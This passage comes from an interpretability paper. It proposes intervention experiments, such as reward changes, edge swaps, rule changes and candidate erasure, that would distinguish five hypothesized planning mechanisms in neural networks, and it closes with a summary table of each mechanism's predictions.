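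Serial chaining from G selects A regardless of F's reward. Starting from both goals, it would reach S from F first, even when x is very small, because F is nearer. Path merging can record that A leads to G and D leads to F, but these sets contain no rewards, so the choice depends on a later step. Superposed subgoals could start with both goals weighted by reward, but would switch at 0.9 only if the weights decayed at the right rate.

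Removing G's reward also distinguishes value backup from a mixture that adds up its contributions. With x = 0.95, S is worth about 0.77 because of F. Value backup keeps only the best option, so S's value should not change when G's reward is removed. In an additive mixture, S should lose the part that came from G.

This proposed test suits networks that have learned to read rewards from their input. An amortized heuristic trained on many values of x could also switch at 0.9, so the test should use values near the switch that the network did not see in training. The Sokoban experiment with two routes was similar but varied the routes' lengths instead of their rewards.

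### Changing an edge midway

Deleting an edge can leave no route to the goal, so swapping the destinations of two edges is better. A swap near the start replaces A→B and D→E with A→E and D→B. A swap near the goal replaces B→C and E→F with B→F and E→C. Either swap makes D the right first move.

Suppose the network reads the old edges up to some round and the new edges afterward. Serial chaining uses the edge into C in round 2 and the edge into B in round 3, so the swap near the goal can change the answer only if it comes before round 2, and the swap near the start only if it comes before round 3. Superposed subgoals have the same deadlines, but in a forward search the swap near the start has the earlier deadline.

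Path merging reads the edges only once, to build its first sets, so every swap has the same early deadline. Value backup reads the edges in every round, so it can still correct itself after a later swap. If the swap comes after round 4, value backup's first move changes one round later for the swap near the start and two rounds later for the swap near the goal. For an amortized heuristic, the deadlines need not get earlier or later with distance.

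Cheng and Zhang (2026) ran a similar test in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*. They trained four-layer transformers on paths of three to six links, and some of the networks fed six continuous thoughts back into themselves before answering. They ran a network on two versions of a graph that differed by one swap, then copied a single thought from the second run into the first, leaving the original prompt in place. If the search had already used the swapped edge, the copied thought would carry the result and the answer would change. Otherwise, the later steps would read the original edge and the answer would stay the same.

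In a network that had to answer from its thoughts alone, swaps near the start took effect at early steps and deeper swaps only at later ones, which is the order a forward search would follow. The effect was much less clear in a network that could also use the prompt when it answered, and absent in one that used blank "pause" tokens instead of thoughts. Eight of the first network's 20 main components, which include its attention heads, were enough to keep most of the effect. Cheng and Zhang also compared the networks' activations with the steps of a backward search and found no consistent match.

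### Changing a rule after training

If a network reads the edges from its prompt, replacing C→G with F→G only gives it another problem of a familiar kind. The test therefore needs a rule stored in the weights during training.

Suppose an agent has always played on the nine-node graph without seeing a list of edges. After training, the move from C to G stops working and a move from F to G opens. The researcher lets the agent practice from C and F, but never from S, and then starts it at S. If the network computes a route from a stored model of the moves, the agent can combine the new moves with the old ones and go to D. If the network uses an amortized heuristic, practice from C and F would not change the agent's move at S, so it should still go to A.

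We would expect the same result from the other four mechanisms, so the test separates them only from stored answers. It would also detect values that spread during training rather than at run time. The result is less clear for a mixed system such as plan-until-habit, which might search and still go to A.

This version is also a proposal. A researcher could try a more direct version in the Sokoban agent by editing the weights that encode how a push moves a box, then checking whether whole routes change to match. The chess experiments by Mészáros and colleagues changed the pieces on the board but kept the rules.

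Cheng and Zhang looked for heuristics in the opposite way, by keeping the right answer the same and changing a feature that a shortcut might use. In their training graphs, the right destination tended to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one. Reversing this difference strongly affected the accuracy of networks that answered directly or after pause tokens, but had little effect on those with continuous thoughts. A similar test here would add edges into G from nodes that S cannot reach. A large drop in accuracy would reveal a shortcut, but a network without such a drop might be using a different one.

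### Removing one candidate

After two rounds of backward search, the candidates for the step before C are B and H. If a researcher erases B, superposed subgoals should still include H. Serial chaining holds only one candidate, so if that candidate is B, erasing it forces the search to stop or return to C. Adding an edge from S to H makes the outcome visible in the first move. With superposed subgoals, the first move should stay H when B is erased and change to A when H is erased.

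The same erasure has different effects in other algorithms. In path merging, suppose that after the first merge the researcher erases the record that B leads to G. A still gains G on time, because A's set already includes C, and C's set includes G. In value backup, setting B to zero after round 2 makes A zero in round 3, but B recovers in that round and A reaches 0.81 in round 4, one round late. An amortized heuristic holds no list of candidates, so there is no particular pattern to expect.

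Redundancy can hide such effects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal case in which two nodes copy the same input and the output is on if either node is on. A circuit with either node alone reproduces every output, so even choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie. Switching off one node at a time shows that both explanations are wrong, because the output doesn't change either time.

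According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, damaging activations reveals every part of a chain but can miss parallel alternatives, while restoring parts of a damaged run reveals the alternatives but can miss most of a chain. A researcher should therefore both erase B in a normal run and restore B alone in a run without B or H.

Experiments on other systems have come close to this test. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model used "habit" instead. When Cruz disrupted one of two good lines in Leela, it switched to the other. In the Sokoban agent, two routes stayed active after researchers removed the connections that let one suppress the other. These results show that alternatives can coexist, but they lack the timing data that would distinguish all five mechanisms.

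### The predictions together

| Test | Serial backward chaining | Path merging | Value backup | Amortized heuristic | Superposed subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links per round | One | Doubling | One | No steady growth | One |
| Mark on H | Only if it tries H | Yes | Yes, 0.9 | Not needed | Yes, with B |
| Reward x at F | Stays with A | Depends on a later step | Switches to D at 0.9 | Depends on training | Depends on the weights |
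| Edge swap midway | Earlier deadline near the goal | Same early deadline for all edges | Corrects itself if rounds remain | No order by distance | Earlier deadline near the goal |
| New rule after training | Can switch to D | Can switch to D | Can switch to D | Stays with A | Can switch to D |
| B erased once marked | Stops or returns to C | A marked on time | A marked one round late | No particular pattern | H survives |

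In these simple forms, any two mechanisms differ on at least two tests. Some variants remain inseparable:

- A mixture of subgoals can keep its old nodes, reread the edges in every round, shrink each weight by the discount and retain only the largest contribution. It then performs value backup, so no test could tell the two apart.
- The forward and backward versions of path merging differ only in where the network stores each set, which none of these tests measures.
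- Serial chaining and superposed subgoals make the same predictions when every node has only one predecessor, as in a tree, because the mixture never contains more than one node.
- Stored values and stored moves both count as amortized heuristics here. None of the six tests separates an agent that looks up a value for each neighbor from one that looks up its next move directly.
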